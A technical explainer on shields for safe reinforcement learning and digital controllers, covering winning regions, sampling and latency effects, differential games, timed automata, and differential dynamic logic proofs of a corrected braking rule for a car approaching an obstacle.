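# From continuous-time safety proofs to shields that run on digital controllers

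## Winning regions, shields and digital controllers

A shield is software that sits between an agent, usually one that has learned by trial and error, and the physical system the agent controls. It allows an action if a proof shows that the system can stay safe afterwards. Otherwise it replaces the action or removes it from the agent's choices. The proof relies on a mathematical model, and in many such models the controller can observe and correct the system at every instant. Real controllers are digital. They read their sensors at intervals, take time to compute, and hold each command until the next reading, so a strategy that is safe in the model can fail on the real system.

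The gap matters in practice. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009), a case study of the standard for collision-free rail traffic, derived the constraints that a train controller's parameters must satisfy. The constraints that keep the train's motion safe when the controller acts on samples were among the least obvious, and the official specification did not state them.

### The safety game

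Computer scientists treat the problem as a game between the controller and an environment, or adversary, which stands for everything the controller does not command, such as wind, friction and other drivers. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) define the finite version in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*. In each turn, the controller picks an action a in the current state s, and the environment picks the next state from a set N(s, a) of possible successors. In the simplest safety game, the designer marks some states as unsafe, and the controller wins if the play never visits one, however long it lasts. The game has no probabilities, so a barely possible successor counts as much as a likely one.

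The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can keep the system safe whatever the environment does. It is usually smaller than the set of safe states, because from some safe states the environment can force the system into an unsafe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and the outflow may drop to zero. To limit wear on the valve, each new setting must be kept for at least three seconds. If the valve has just opened at 95 litres, the tank is not yet overflowing, but six more litres may flow in before the valve can close. That state is therefore outside the winning region, and the shield must keep the system from reaching it by forbidding the valve to open above 93 litres.

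In symbols, the winning region W is the largest set of safe states such that every s in W has at least one action a with N(s, a) ⊆ W. An algorithm can find it in a finite game by starting from all safe states and striking out, round after round, those that have no such action. The most permissive strategy then follows directly:

P(s) = { a : N(s, a) ⊆ W }

The strategy assigns a set of actions to each state and leaves the choice among them open. According to Cano and colleagues, such a strategy disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

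Physical systems move through a continuum of states, so control engineers define the same objects with differential equations. *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems* (Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues, 2013) considers a system x′ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the control input and w a disturbance. Let K be the set of states that satisfy the safety constraint. The discriminating kernel contains every starting state in K from which some control signal keeps x(t) in K at all times up to a chosen horizon, against every disturbance signal. This kernel, also called the maximal robust controlled invariant set, is the winning region of the continuous game. Treating the control input as adversarial too gives the smaller invariance kernel, the set of states from which no combination of control and disturbance signals can take the system out of K within the horizon.

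### From strategy to shield

A shield applies the most permissive strategy while the system runs. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put it. A preemptive shield comes before the agent and gives it the list P(s) of permitted actions at every step. A post-posed shield comes after the agent and passes on the proposed action if it is in P(s), or replaces it with a member of P(s) if it is not. Either way, P(s) must contain at least one action in every state s the system reaches.

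*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) instead distinguishes pre-shields from post-shields by when they are introduced. A pre-shield is already active during training, so the agent trains on safe actions only, while a post-shield is added afterwards to correct an agent that trained without it. The timing makes a large difference to performance even when both shields enforce the same strategy. In a cruise-control task, where a car must follow another as closely as possible without crashing, the pre-shielded agent ended with a cost of 6,912. The post-shielded agent ended with 11,371 when the shield chose safe replacement actions at random, and 10,768 when it chose them to keep the cost low. An agent trained without a shield may have learned to rely on actions that the shield then blocks.

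The agent does not have to be learned. Mitchell, Yeh and colleagues (2016), in *Ensuring Safety for Sampled Data Systems*, filter the commands of a human pilot flying a simulated quadrotor. The filter leaves commands inside the safe set unchanged and moves any other command to a nearby safe value.

### The digital loop

In that quadrotor, as in most computer-controlled machines, four parts form a loop. The machine itself, which engineers call the plant, moves continuously. Sensors read its state at separate instants t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on. A digital controller computes a command from each reading, and actuators hold the command until the next one arrives:

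u(t) = π(x(tₖ)) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

Here π is the control strategy, and the sampling period T is the time between successive readings. The command that stays constant between readings is called a held input, and the mechanism that holds it is called a zero-order hold. In the models of Mitchell and his co-authors, the controller must wait for the next reading to change its command, but the disturbance may change at any moment.

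The formula assumes that the command takes effect at the instant of the reading. In reality, there is a delay between measuring the state and the resulting action taking effect, called latency. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that detects a pedestrian. By the time the car responds, the pedestrian has moved, so the response must be safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached by then. The period between readings may also vary, which is called jitter. The quadrotor filter assumed a fixed period and no feedback delay, and Mitchell and colleagues left realistic values of both to future work.

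The procedure that removes losing states also needs a finite number of states, but position and speed are real numbers. A finite abstraction therefore divides the continuous state space into cells and treats each cell as one state of a finite game. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that builds shields in this way. In the construction of Brorholt and colleagues, cell c leads to cell c′ under action a if at least one state in c can reach at least one state in c′. The controller knows only which cell the system is in, so an action counts as safe only if it is safe from every point of that cell. A strategy that is safe in the finite game is provably safe in the underlying system too, as long as the list of possible moves between cells is complete.

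A discrete-time model of the plant gives the state at tₖ₊₁ from the state and command at tₖ. It matches the separate instants at which the controller acts, but leaves out every state the plant passes through in between. Suppose a robot moves at 10 metres per second and reads its position every half second. It covers 5 metres between readings, so it can cross a forbidden strip 3 metres wide without taking a reading inside it. The run would then count as safe in the discrete-time model. Platzer (2012) notes in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that discrete-time approximations in general give limited information about behaviour between their time points. This omission is easy to miss when it is part of a definition. For example, Brorholt and colleagues define a run as safe if each state in the sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … is safe. In their periodic systems those are the states at the ends of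 periods, so their safety theorem covers these states and not the path between them.

Continuous-time models do include every state on the path, but they assume the controller can react at any point along it. The most permissive continuous-time strategies restrict the input only on the boundary of the winning region. Mitchell and colleagues call these strategies "impossible to implement" because they require constant knowledge of the state and the ability to change the input at any time. The realistic model combines a continuous plant with held inputs. Its winning region, the sampled-data winning region, contains the states from which a controller can keep the plant safe at all times while changing the input only at sampling instants.

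### Soundness, permissiveness and two kinds of loss

A shield is sound if every action it permits keeps the real system safe at all times, including between samples. A proof can establish this only to the extent that the model matches the system. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, the controller wins as soon as the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. This convention is sensible because no strategy can guard against everything, but it means that even a shield with a correct proof does not guarantee safety if a vehicle's brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

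Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Platzer observes that a car controller that never moves also satisfies the requirement not to pass a stoplight. To be useful, a shield must also be permissive, which can be measured by the size of the region in which it lets the system operate or by the set of actions it allows at each state in that region. Mitchell and colleagues use both measures. They divide the safe region into a free part, where the agent may apply any input for the coming period, and a mandatory part, where only some inputs are allowed. They offer three strategies for the mandatory part. The most permissive accepts any input that keeps the next reading inside the required safe set, even right at its edge. A stricter one accepts only inputs that leave the system at least as far from the edge as before, and the strictest accepts only those that drive it as deep inside as possible. All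 three work from the same states, so they are equally permissive by the first measure, though they can differ greatly in the actions they allow.

A shield for a digital controller will normally allow less than the ideal continuous-time strategy, and the shortfall has two sources. Write W_c for the continuous-time winning region, W_T for the sampled-data winning region with period T, and W_m for the region that some sound method actually computes. Then

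W_m ⊆ W_T ⊆ W_c

The right-hand inclusion holds because a continuous-time controller can also hold its input constant over each period. States in W_c but not in W_T are unavoidable loss: they are safe for a continuous-time controller but for no controller with the given period (and latency, if any). States in W_T but not in W_m are conservatism: a sampled controller could safely allow them, but the method forbids them because its bounds are loose. The same division applies to the actions at a single state. An engineer can reduce conservatism with tighter analysis or more computation, but reducing unavoidable loss requires changing the machine, for example by sampling faster.

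Both losses occur in a small example by Mitchell and colleagues. A point falls at speed 1 through a Y-shaped corridor, and the controller can set the point's sideways speed to any value between −1 and 1. The arms slope at 45 degrees, so a point in the right arm must move left at nearly full speed until it is above the vertical leg, and then stop moving sideways. A continuous-time controller can do this from anywhere in the arm.

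Now let the sampling period be 2. A controller that takes a reading at (1, 1) has to choose a speed close to −1 to stay inside the arm, but holding that speed for a whole period drives the point through the left wall of the leg. This state is therefore an unavoidable loss. A point that starts at (4, 4) can stay safe. It moves left at full speed through the readings at times 0 and 2 and reaches (0, 0) at time 4, when the controller can set the sideways speed to zero and let it fall down the leg forever. Yet the paper's algorithm, run over enough periods, also rejects (4, 4). It requires every state along the way to be one from which a controller could start afresh, and the point passes through (1, 1) at time 3. The controller takes no reading then, so the point is not in danger and the rejection is due only to conservatism. The split between unavoidable loss and conservatism is easier to define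 than to measure. Even for this toy corridor, the paper computes only the approximation and sketches the true region.

### A car and an obstacle

A further example can be solved by hand and shows the drawbacks of each remedy. A car travels at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d. Its controller can either accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. The car never reverses, and stopping exactly at the obstacle counts as safe. Prebet and Platzer (2024) pose the problem in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, with a wall as the obstacle and a controller that runs at least once every T seconds. The obstacle stands still and no disturbance acts on the car, so any loss of safety must come from the controller's timing or from the information available to it.

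Braking to a stop takes v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2, and so covers a distance of v²/(2B). With brakes of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 10 metres per second needs 6.25 metres and a car at 20 metres per second needs 25. In continuous time the car is safe exactly when

v²/(2B) ≤ d

If the inequality holds, the controller can stop the car in time by braking at once. Otherwise the car cannot stop in time, because no other action stops it sooner. Platzer proved this equivalence in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for systems that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. The inequality therefore describes the winning region exactly.

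The most permissive continuous-time strategy allows both accelerating and braking while v²/(2B) is smaller than d, and only braking once they are equal. A digital controller that follows this rule can hit the obstacle because it may start to accelerate just short of the boundary and must then hold that command until the next reading.

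## How a proven strategy becomes unsafe when it is sampled

### Missing the boundary

Suppose the car from the previous section follows the most permissive continuous-time rule, which forces it to brake only at the boundary of the winning region. It travels at v = 20 m/s, accelerates at A = 2 m/s², brakes at B = 5 m/s² and reads its state every T = 0.5 seconds. Its braking distance is 400/10 = 40 metres. At one reading, the obstacle is a few millimetres more than 40 metres away. The rule still permits acceleration, and the controller accelerates.

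A continuous-time controller would reach the boundary in less than a millisecond and switch to the brakes. The digital controller holds its command for the whole half second. In that time the car covers

vT + AT²/2 = 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres

and reaches 21 m/s. It now needs 21²/10 = 44.1 metres to stop and has 29.75. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle at √(21² − 2·5·29.75), or about 12 m/s.

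The proof behind the rule is correct, but it assumes the controller brakes at the instant the car reaches the boundary. A sampled controller will almost never take a reading at that instant, and by its next reading the car is outside the winning region.

In this example, sampling rules out an action but no states. If the controller had braked at the reading, the car would have stopped just short of the obstacle, because full braking can safely be held for any length of time. The state therefore also belongs to the sampled-data winning region. Losing the option to accelerate from it is unavoidable, because with this period no controller can safely choose to accelerate from 20 m/s unless the obstacle is at least 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres away. The corrected braking rule includes this allowance.

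Rules that intervene gradually can fail too. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, study controllers that use a barrier function, a function of the state whose sign shows whether the state is in the safe set. The controller limits the function's rate of change so that the system slows as it approaches the edge of the safe set. Meeting that limit only at the moments when the controller takes a reading does not ensure safety. Suppose a robot's speed towards a wall, in centimetres per second, may be at most three times its distance from the wall in centimetres. If the robot adjusts its speed continuously, it never reaches the wall. But if it takes a reading 10 centimetres away and holds the permitted 30 centimetres per second for half a second, it hits the wall, because that speed would carry it 15 centimetres.

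### Violations between readings

A constraint can also hold at every reading and fail in between, as it did for the robot that crossed a forbidden strip in a single period. Platzer's lecture slides *Reactions & Delays* show how a designer can introduce this fault while repairing another. In his example, a controller with a paddle must keep a bouncing ball from rising above height 5. The first controller hits the ball downwards whenever it is rising between heights 4 and 5. Platzer proves this controller safe in a model where the ball cannot pass height 5 without the controller running. If the controller is only guaranteed to run once a second, the ball can rise from below 4 to above 5 between two runs.

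The next version hits the ball if its predicted height after one second exceeds 5. In units where gravity is 1, a ball at height x that rises at speed v will then be at height x + v − ½. This version fails because the ball may rise above 5 and fall back within the second. For example, a ball at height 4.9 with speed 0.6 will be at exactly 5 one second later, so the controller doesn't hit it, but the ball peaks at 5.08 in between. A log of the readings would show no violation. Platzer's final version also checks the height of the peak when the ball will reach it before the next run, and he proves that version safe.

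### The adversary's advantage between readings

The obstacle and the ball follow fixed laws, but an adversary can also exploit the timing of the readings. Suppose two cars with the same brakes drive one behind the other at 20 m/s. If the rear driver could respond at once, any gap would be safe, since both cars would brake together and the gap would stay constant. If the rear driver instead gets a reading every half second, the front car may brake just after one. The rear car then travels 10 metres at 20 m/s before it starts to brake. Both cars need 40 metres to stop once they brake, so they collide if the gap was less than 10 metres.

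The advantage comes from the order of choices. In the sampled-data kernel of Mitchell and colleagues, a state can be safe for one period only if

there is an input u such that, for every disturbance signal w(·), x(t) ∈ K for all t in the period.

The controller commits to u first, and the disturbance can then depend on u. Continuous-time theory often gives the controller more information. In a differential game, where two players steer a system that follows a differential equation, one player may be able to respond immediately to the other's current move. Krasovskii (1978) calls a rule for doing so a counterstrategy in *Control under Incomplete Information and Differential Games*, an address to the International Congress of Mathematicians. The controller's counterstrategy is a function u(t, x, w) of the time, the state and the current disturbance, while an ordinary "pure" strategy u(t, x)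 depends only on the time and the state.

In some games this difference persists however short the period is. Suppose x′ = u·w, where the controller chooses u and the adversary chooses w, each either −1 or 1. The controller tries to keep x from rising above its starting value of 0. If it sees w first, it can choose u = −w, and x falls. A sampled controller has to choose u first, so the adversary can set w = u, and x rises at speed 1. Halving the period does not help, because the adversary can match each new choice of u.

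The order stops mattering in the limit of short periods if, at every position and for every direction s,

min over u of max over w of s·f(t, x, u, w) = max over w of min over u of s·f(t, x, u, w).

Mathematicians call this the Isaacs condition, or the saddle point condition in the small game. It holds whenever the control and the disturbance appear in separate terms of a sum, as the accelerations of the two cars do. It fails for x′ = u·w, because with s = 1 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1.

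*On Calculating the Value of a Differential Game* (Gomoyunov and Kornev, 2016) computes the effect for a more complex system. An object moves in a plane, and the control pushes it in one of four directions. The disturbance turns that push by 45 degrees to either side and adds a push of its own. The control tries to bring the object's coordinates close to given targets at set times. With best play on both sides, the combined miss was about 1.52 when the control could respond to the disturbance's current move, and about 2.46 when the disturbance could respond to the control's current move, which is the case a digital controller has to plan for.

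### How far faster sampling helps

Under fairly general conditions, a controller that samples fast enough does almost as well as the ideal one. The theory behind this result goes back to *An alternative for the game problem of convergence* (Subbotin and Krasovskii, 1970). Krasovskii stated it in a form that suits digital control in his 1978 address. In his step-by-step motions, as in the digital loop of the previous section, the control input is held constant during each step while the disturbance varies freely. He defined continuous-time motion under a strategy as the limit of these motions as the longest step shrinks to zero. He needed this definition because optimal strategies are often too irregular to put directly into a differential equation.

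The theorem applies to safety if each run is scored by its smallest distance to the unsafe set, with distance counted as negative inside that set. Let c be the best score the controller can guarantee in the ideal game. Then for every ε > 0 there is a step length α > 0 such that, if no step is longer than α, the optimal strategy keeps the score at or above c − ε against every disturbance. The steps need not be equal, so the guarantee still holds under jitter as long as no step exceeds α.

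The theorem has several conditions:

- The game lasts for a fixed, finite time.
- The equation of motion is continuous, its solutions are unique and stay bounded, and both players choose from closed and bounded sets.
- The measure of success depends continuously on the path.
- Either the Isaacs condition holds, or c is the value of the game in which the adversary can respond to the controller's current input.

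The theorem guarantees safety only when c is positive. An engineer can then choose ε smaller than c, and some positive sampling period keeps the system safe for the whole duration. On the boundary of the winning region, c is zero, so the theorem does not rule out the system entering the unsafe set by up to ε. A most permissive shield lets the agent go up to that boundary.

The car example shows how such an error shrinks as the sampling period gets shorter, although the car's rule is not one of Krasovskii's optimal strategies. With a period of 0.5 seconds, the car is 14.35 metres short of the distance it needs to stop. With a period of 5 milliseconds, it is 14 centimetres short and still hits the obstacle. The impact speed falls more slowly, roughly with the square root of the period, so sampling a hundred times as fast only reduces it from 12 to 1.2 m/s.

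Krasovskii also warns that arbitrarily small errors in the measured state can invalidate the guarantee. His remedy is to simulate a model of the system, called a guide, on the controller's computer and steer the real system to follow it. The result is again close to the optimum when the errors and the steps are small enough.

Krasovskii also considers random inputs, which can help where the Isaacs condition fails. In the game x′ = u·w, a controller that tosses a coin at each reading will keep x near zero if w is independent of the coin tosses. The guarantee then holds with any chosen probability below one, but it requires the two players' actions to be at least nearly independent over short intervals. Krasovskii accepts this assumption for a game against nature but says it needs separate justification against an intelligent opponent. A shield's designer therefore cannot assume independence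 without justification if the disturbance can react to the held input.

### Strategies that must switch faster and faster

The theorem covers a fixed duration, but a shield usually has to work for as long as the machine runs. Over unlimited time, continuous-time games allow two kinds of strategy that no computer can carry out.

One kind of strategy takes infinitely many actions in a finite time, for instance at times 0, ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on. This is called Zeno behaviour. It can count as a win in a safety game, because play never gets past time 1 and so never reaches an unsafe state that would come later. The usual remedies are to require the controller to let time advance as well as avoid unsafe states, or to assume that every loop in the system takes a minimum time.

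These cures do not exclude the other kind of strategy, which Cassez, Henzinger and Raskin (2002), in *A Comparison of Control Problems for Timed and Hybrid Systems*, discovered. Their example is a timed automaton, a finite-state machine with clocks that all run at the same rate. Its transitions can test the clocks and reset them to zero. The controller must keep the automaton going round a loop of three locations, l₀, l₁ and l₂, and the timing rules make a clock x keep a running total:

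value of x on returning to l₀ = value on the previous return + time spent in l₂

The controller must wait in l₂ for more than zero time in every round. If x is above 1 when the automaton returns to l₀, the automaton must enter the bad location, so the controller has less than one unit of waiting time to spread over infinitely many rounds.

A continuous-time controller can do this by waiting ¼ of a unit, then ⅛, then 1/16, and so on. Each round lasts longer than one unit, so time advances normally, and the controller takes at most three actions per unit. A sampled controller must wait at least one full period in every round. If the unit is a second and the period is a millisecond, it fails after about 1,000 rounds, or 17 minutes. With a period of a microsecond, it fails on about the twelfth day. Cassez and colleagues conclude that no sampled controller, however short its period, can keep this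 automaton safe forever, although a continuous-time controller can.

A limit on the number of actions per second does not rule out such strategies, as the example shows. The definition has to require a minimum time between actions, and Cassez and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into a sampled one. *A Zero-Sum Differential Game with Exit Time* (2024) includes this requirement in its version of the Krasovskii–Subbotin strategies, where the controller corrects its input at an infinite sequence of times with a positive lower bound on the gaps between them.

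An engineer would therefore like to know in advance whether any sampling period will work. For any timed automaton, an algorithm can check whether a given period works. The same is true for rectangular automata, a larger class in which variables may change at any rate between fixed bounds. But Cassez and colleagues proved that whether a working period exists is undecidable, even for timed automata, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. An engineer can still test 10 milliseconds, then 5, then 1, and stop at the first success, but repeated failures don't prove that a shorter period would also fail.

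The proof uses two-counter machines, simple computers that can add one to a counter, subtract one and test for zero. No algorithm can predict in general whether such a machine will reach a given state. Cassez and colleagues store each counter in the difference between two clocks. If the controller samples b times per time unit, the difference is always a multiple of 1/b, and the automaton can count up to about b. Faster sampling allows larger numbers, so when every possible period is considered, the machine's memory has no limit and prediction becomes impossible in general.

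### Testing a strategy for tolerance of delay

An engineer who already has a strategy can ask whether it would still be safe if every reaction came a little late. De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, in *Almost ASAP Semantics*, turn this into a formal test for controllers written as timed automata. The usual interpretation of such a controller is "as soon as possible": it takes each action at the first instant its conditions allow, and notices each event the moment it happens. The "almost as soon as possible" interpretation relaxes this by a single number Δ:

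- An action becomes compulsory only after it has been possible for longer than Δ.
- The controller may notice an event up to Δ after it occurs.
- The controller may treat a condition on a clock as true if the clock is within Δ of satisfying it.

One strategy thus becomes a set of variants that act slightly early or slightly late, and it passes the test only if all of them avoid the unsafe states. A strategy that passes for one Δ also passes for every smaller Δ, so a faster computer never makes it unsafe.

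A strategy that passes for some positive Δ can run on real hardware. De Wulf and colleagues prove this for a simple program that repeats one loop: it reads the clock, checks for new events, evaluates the conditions and takes at most one action. If L is the longest time the loop may take and P is the interval between ticks of the digital clock, the program behaves as one of the permitted variants whenever

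3L + 4P < Δ.

In their running example, the controller sends a signal A once per time unit. The environment answers with B, no sooner than one unit after the controller's last reply, and the controller must then reply with C before a deadline measured from A. In theory, the controller replies to B instantly and meets a deadline of one unit. It passes the test only for Δ = 0, because each late reply delays the next B and the delays add up. If a unit is a second and every reply takes 10 milliseconds, the controller misses the deadline after about 100 rounds. It could avoid this only by replying faster each time, as in the automaton of Cassez and colleagues.

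With a deadline of two units, the same controller passes for every Δ below one third. De Wulf and colleagues consider running it on a Lego Mindstorms brick with a loop of 6 milliseconds, a clock that ticks every millisecond and a clock drift of at most 1 per cent. A version of the inequality that allows for drift requires Δ to be above about 63 milliseconds, which is far below the upper limit of 333 milliseconds. Drift accounts for about 40 of the 63 milliseconds, so it matters more than the loop time on this device.

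Unlike the search for a sampling period, the search for a suitable Δ has an algorithm. De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues (2004) proved in *Robustness and Implementability of Timed Automata* that one can decide whether a given strategy is correct for some positive Δ. Their *Robust Safety of Timed Automata* gives an algorithm that also covers clock drift. The difference is more likely due to timing errors than to the strategy being fixed. The undecidability proof of Cassez and colleagues relies on exact sampling to store numbers in clock differences, and the Almost ASAP test requires safety under every small timing error, which would blur those numbers. Their proof also works when the controller has no choice, so fixing the strategy would not by itself make the sampling problem decidable.

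An engineer can also use the test to find out how slow the hardware may be. Because smaller delays are always at least as safe, the engineer can find the largest tolerable Δ to any desired precision by repeatedly halving an interval. However, these controllers base their decisions only on clocks and events. A braking rule also depends on speed and distance, so its proof has to include how far the car moves before the controller can react.

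## Proving a controller with its reaction time in the model

Platzer proved the car's braking condition in differential dynamic logic, which can also describe a controller that reacts after a delay. An engineer can therefore include a digital controller's reaction time in the model and prove the controller safe directly.

### Programs that contain physics

The logic describes a machine and its controller together as one hybrid program. Platzer (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, surveys the language, which has only a few instructions:

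- a := 2 sets the variable a to 2.
- ?Q lets the run continue only if condition Q holds.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β.
- α; β runs α and then β.
- α∗ repeats α any number of times.
- {x′ = f(x) & Q} follows a differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q holds throughout.

The condition Q in the last instruction, called the evolution domain constraint, limits how long the physics may run before the program moves on. It is usually a physical fact, for instance that a braking car does not roll backwards.

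The box formula [α]φ is true in a state if every run of the program α from that state ends with φ true, and the diamond formula ⟨α⟩φ is true if at least one run does. Proving safety means proving that some starting condition implies [α]safe. Because a differential equation may stop at any moment, every moment of the motion is the end of some run. The box formula therefore requires safety along the whole path, including between readings.

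Differential game logic divides the choices in a program between two players, Angel and Demon. The box means that Demon can force φ whatever Angel does, and the diamond means that Angel can force φ whatever Demon does. In one of Platzer's examples, a car either accelerates or brakes and then drives for any length of time. Both options have to be safe if the program leaves the choice between them open, but if Demon makes that choice, the car is safe whenever it has room to brake. So when Demon plays the controller and Angel plays the environment, the states where the box formula is true form the controller's winning region.

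### How a constraint can do the controller's work

An event-triggered model uses an evolution domain constraint to make the controller react at the exact moment a condition becomes true. This constraint is easy to misuse, as Platzer (2013) shows in *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays* with the previous section's bouncing ball, which a paddle must keep from rising above height 5. The paddle can act only when the program reaches the controller's code, and the ball might pass 5 while the program is still following the differential equation. An obvious fix is to add the constraint h ≤ 5, where h is the height, so that the motion has to stop at 5 and the controller can run.

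The resulting safety theorem is true but useless, because the model contains no physics above h = 5, so no run can leave the region h ≤ 5 whatever the controller does. Mitsch's course notes *Events and Delay* give a starker example, in which a moving point must not pass a position max, but its controller sets the speed to 1,000 in every cycle. The proof still succeeds when the model includes the constraint x ≤ max.

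The remedy is to model the motion on both sides of the boundary:

{motion & h ≤ 5} ∪ {motion & h ≥ 5}

The ball still has to stop at 5 for the controller to run, but it can now continue upwards if the controller makes the wrong choice. The two regions must overlap at the boundary, or the program could never pass from one to the other. With this change, the proof of Mitsch's reckless controller fails, as it should.

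Platzer's ball controller fails too, because of a fault that the bad constraint had hidden. The paddle reverses the ball's direction. At height 5 the controller hits the ball downwards, but it may run again before the ball has moved. The same condition is then still true, so the controller sends the ball back up. Platzer corrects this by letting the paddle act only on a rising ball. He can then prove the controller safe with an invariant, a condition that stays true from one cycle to the next. The invariant is that the height is between 0 and 5, and a ball at exactly 5 is not rising.

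This model accurately represents what happens after a wrong decision, but it still assumes perfect detection. Platzer's slides therefore distinguish two kinds of constraint. The constraint h ≥ 0 describes the floor, which physically stops the ball. The switch at h = 5 describes a sensor and a computer that monitor the ball continuously, and no such computer exists.

### Replacing the event with a clock

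A time-triggered model drops that assumption. Mitsch's notes give a three-step conversion:

1. Remove the constraints that detect the event.
2. Add a clock t that restarts each time the controller runs, and let the motion continue only while t ≤ ε.
3. Strengthen the controller's conditions to allow for what may happen before its next run.

ε is the longest time that can pass between consecutive runs of the controller. With a fixed sampling period, it equals the period T. The model sets no minimum gap, so a proof also covers jitter as long as no gap exceeds ε. The proof does not cover latency, because in the model each command takes effect at the instant of the reading.

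The third step is simple for Mitsch's moving point. The event-triggered controller may set the speed to 1,000 whenever x < max. The time-triggered controller may do so only if x + 1000ε < max, and otherwise it stops the point.

The ball is harder because, as the previous section showed, the first two steps alone let the ball pass the paddle between two runs of the controller. Predicting its height one second ahead can also miss a peak within that second.

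Platzer therefore adds a check on how high the ball will rise. In units where gravity is 1, a ball at height h with upward speed v will peak at h + v²/2, and the paddle hits a rising ball if this exceeds 5. He proves the new controller safe, but it is needlessly conservative. The quantity h + v²/2 stays constant in free flight, so if the peak will be too high, the condition is already true at the floor. The paddle then strikes the ball straight after the bounce, long before it needs to. Platzer's final version avoids this by applying the check only when v < 1, so that the ball is less than a second from its peak.

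Even this final model assumes that the controller detects every bounce the moment it happens. The floor constraint stops the motion at each bounce, and the program then runs both the bounce and the paddle's code. A real controller that ran once a second would not get this extra reading. Suppose it takes a reading when the ball is at height 0.5 and falling at speed 10. It does nothing because the ball is falling, and about 0.6 seconds later, before its next reading, the ball has bounced and passed height 5. Platzer sets a similar case as an exercise, asking students why it does not refute the theorem.

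### The corrected braking rule

The car that drives towards an obstacle has no bounces, and its time-triggered rule can be derived exactly. Write "motion" for the equations d′ = −v and v′ = a, with v never negative. The event-triggered program is

((a := −B ∪ (?v²/(2B) < d; a := A)); ({motion & v²/(2B) ≤ d} ∪ {motion & v²/(2B) ≥ d}))∗

The controller may always brake, and it may accelerate as long as the braking distance is smaller than d. The time-triggered program is

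((a := −B ∪ (?G; a := A)); t := 0; {motion, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε})∗

where G is the guard, the condition under which the controller may accelerate.

To find G, suppose the car accelerates for t seconds. Its speed becomes v + At, and the distance to the obstacle shrinks by vt + At²/2. The car can still stop in time if

(v + At)²/(2B) ≤ d − vt − At²/2.

As t grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the worst case is t = ε. Putting ε for t, multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives

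v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ d.

The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The second is the extra distance required by the reaction time. It is the distance the car covers before the controller runs again, Aε²/2 + εv, plus A/B times that distance, because the car will be going faster when it starts to brake. For the car of the previous section, with v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and a braking distance of 40 metres, the extra distance is as follows.

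| Longest gap ε | Distance covered before the next run | Increase in braking distance | Total extra distance | Smallest d at which the car may accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10.25 m | 4.10 m | 14.35 m | 54.35 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.01 m | 0.80 m | 2.81 m | 42.81 m |
| 0.01 s | 0.20 m | 0.08 m | 0.28 m | 40.28 m |

The extra distance is almost proportional to ε, because the term εv dominates. It also grows with speed. A car at 40 m/s needs 28.35 extra metres when ε is 0.5 s.

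The rule is no stricter than necessary. If the inequality fails and the car accelerates, the controller may not run again until a full ε later, when the car can no longer stop in time. The set of states from which the car can stop in time by braking is the same for every ε, since full braking can safely be held for a whole cycle, but a larger ε shrinks the set of states in which the car may accelerate.

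A shield can restore some of that freedom if it checks each command separately. For a command a between −B and A that does not stop the car within the cycle, the same derivation gives an extra distance of (a/B + 1)(aε²/2 + εv). With ε = 0.5 seconds, coasting needs 10 extra metres, braking at half strength needs 4.84 and full braking needs none. At 50 metres from the obstacle, the shield would have to block full acceleration but could let the agent coast.

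### Reusing the event-triggered proof

Time-triggered proofs are harder than event-triggered ones because they require predicting the effect of each command over a whole cycle. Engineers have therefore often proved an event-triggered model first and then moved to a time-triggered one. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer (2014) note in *Refactoring, Refinement, and Reasoning* that in earlier robot case studies this meant verifying every property again after the change.

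*Differential Refinement Logic* (Loos and Platzer, 2016) shows how to reuse the first proof. The logic adds formulas of the form α ≤ β, which is true in a state if β can reach every state that α can reach from there. If β is safe and α ≤ β, then α is safe too. In the car example, α is the time-triggered program and β is the event-triggered one. The event-triggered program may end a period of continuous motion at any moment before the event, so it can match each cycle of the time-triggered program, provided the time-triggered car never leaves the region v²/(2B) ≤ d.

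Loos and Platzer proved this relation once for a general pair of programs. In both, the controller may always choose a fixed fallback command, such as full braking, and may choose any other command that passes a guard. Let E be the region whose boundary triggers the event. To transfer the safety proof to a particular system, an engineer has to show three things:

- Within E, every command that passes the time-triggered guard also passes the event-triggered one.
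- From any state in E, the fallback command keeps the system in E for up to ε.
- From any state in E, every command that passes the time-triggered guard keeps the system in E for up to ε.

For the car, the last condition is the corrected braking rule. The condition on the fallback requires that the controller can hold one fixed command for a whole cycle from every state in E. This requirement explains why the car's safe region does not shrink, but it also limits the method. Where reaction time shrinks the safe region as well as the set of allowed actions, the full continuous-time winning region does not meet the requirement, and the engineer has to start with a smaller region as E.

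The method also assumes that the event-triggered system never leaves the region E, which Loos and Platzer illustrate with a car that must stop at a sign. E can be "at least the braking distance from the sign", because a braking car moves along the boundary of that region without crossing it. "At least 10 feet from the sign" is unsuitable because the car passes the 10-foot mark while it brakes, and at high speed it would also overrun the sign.

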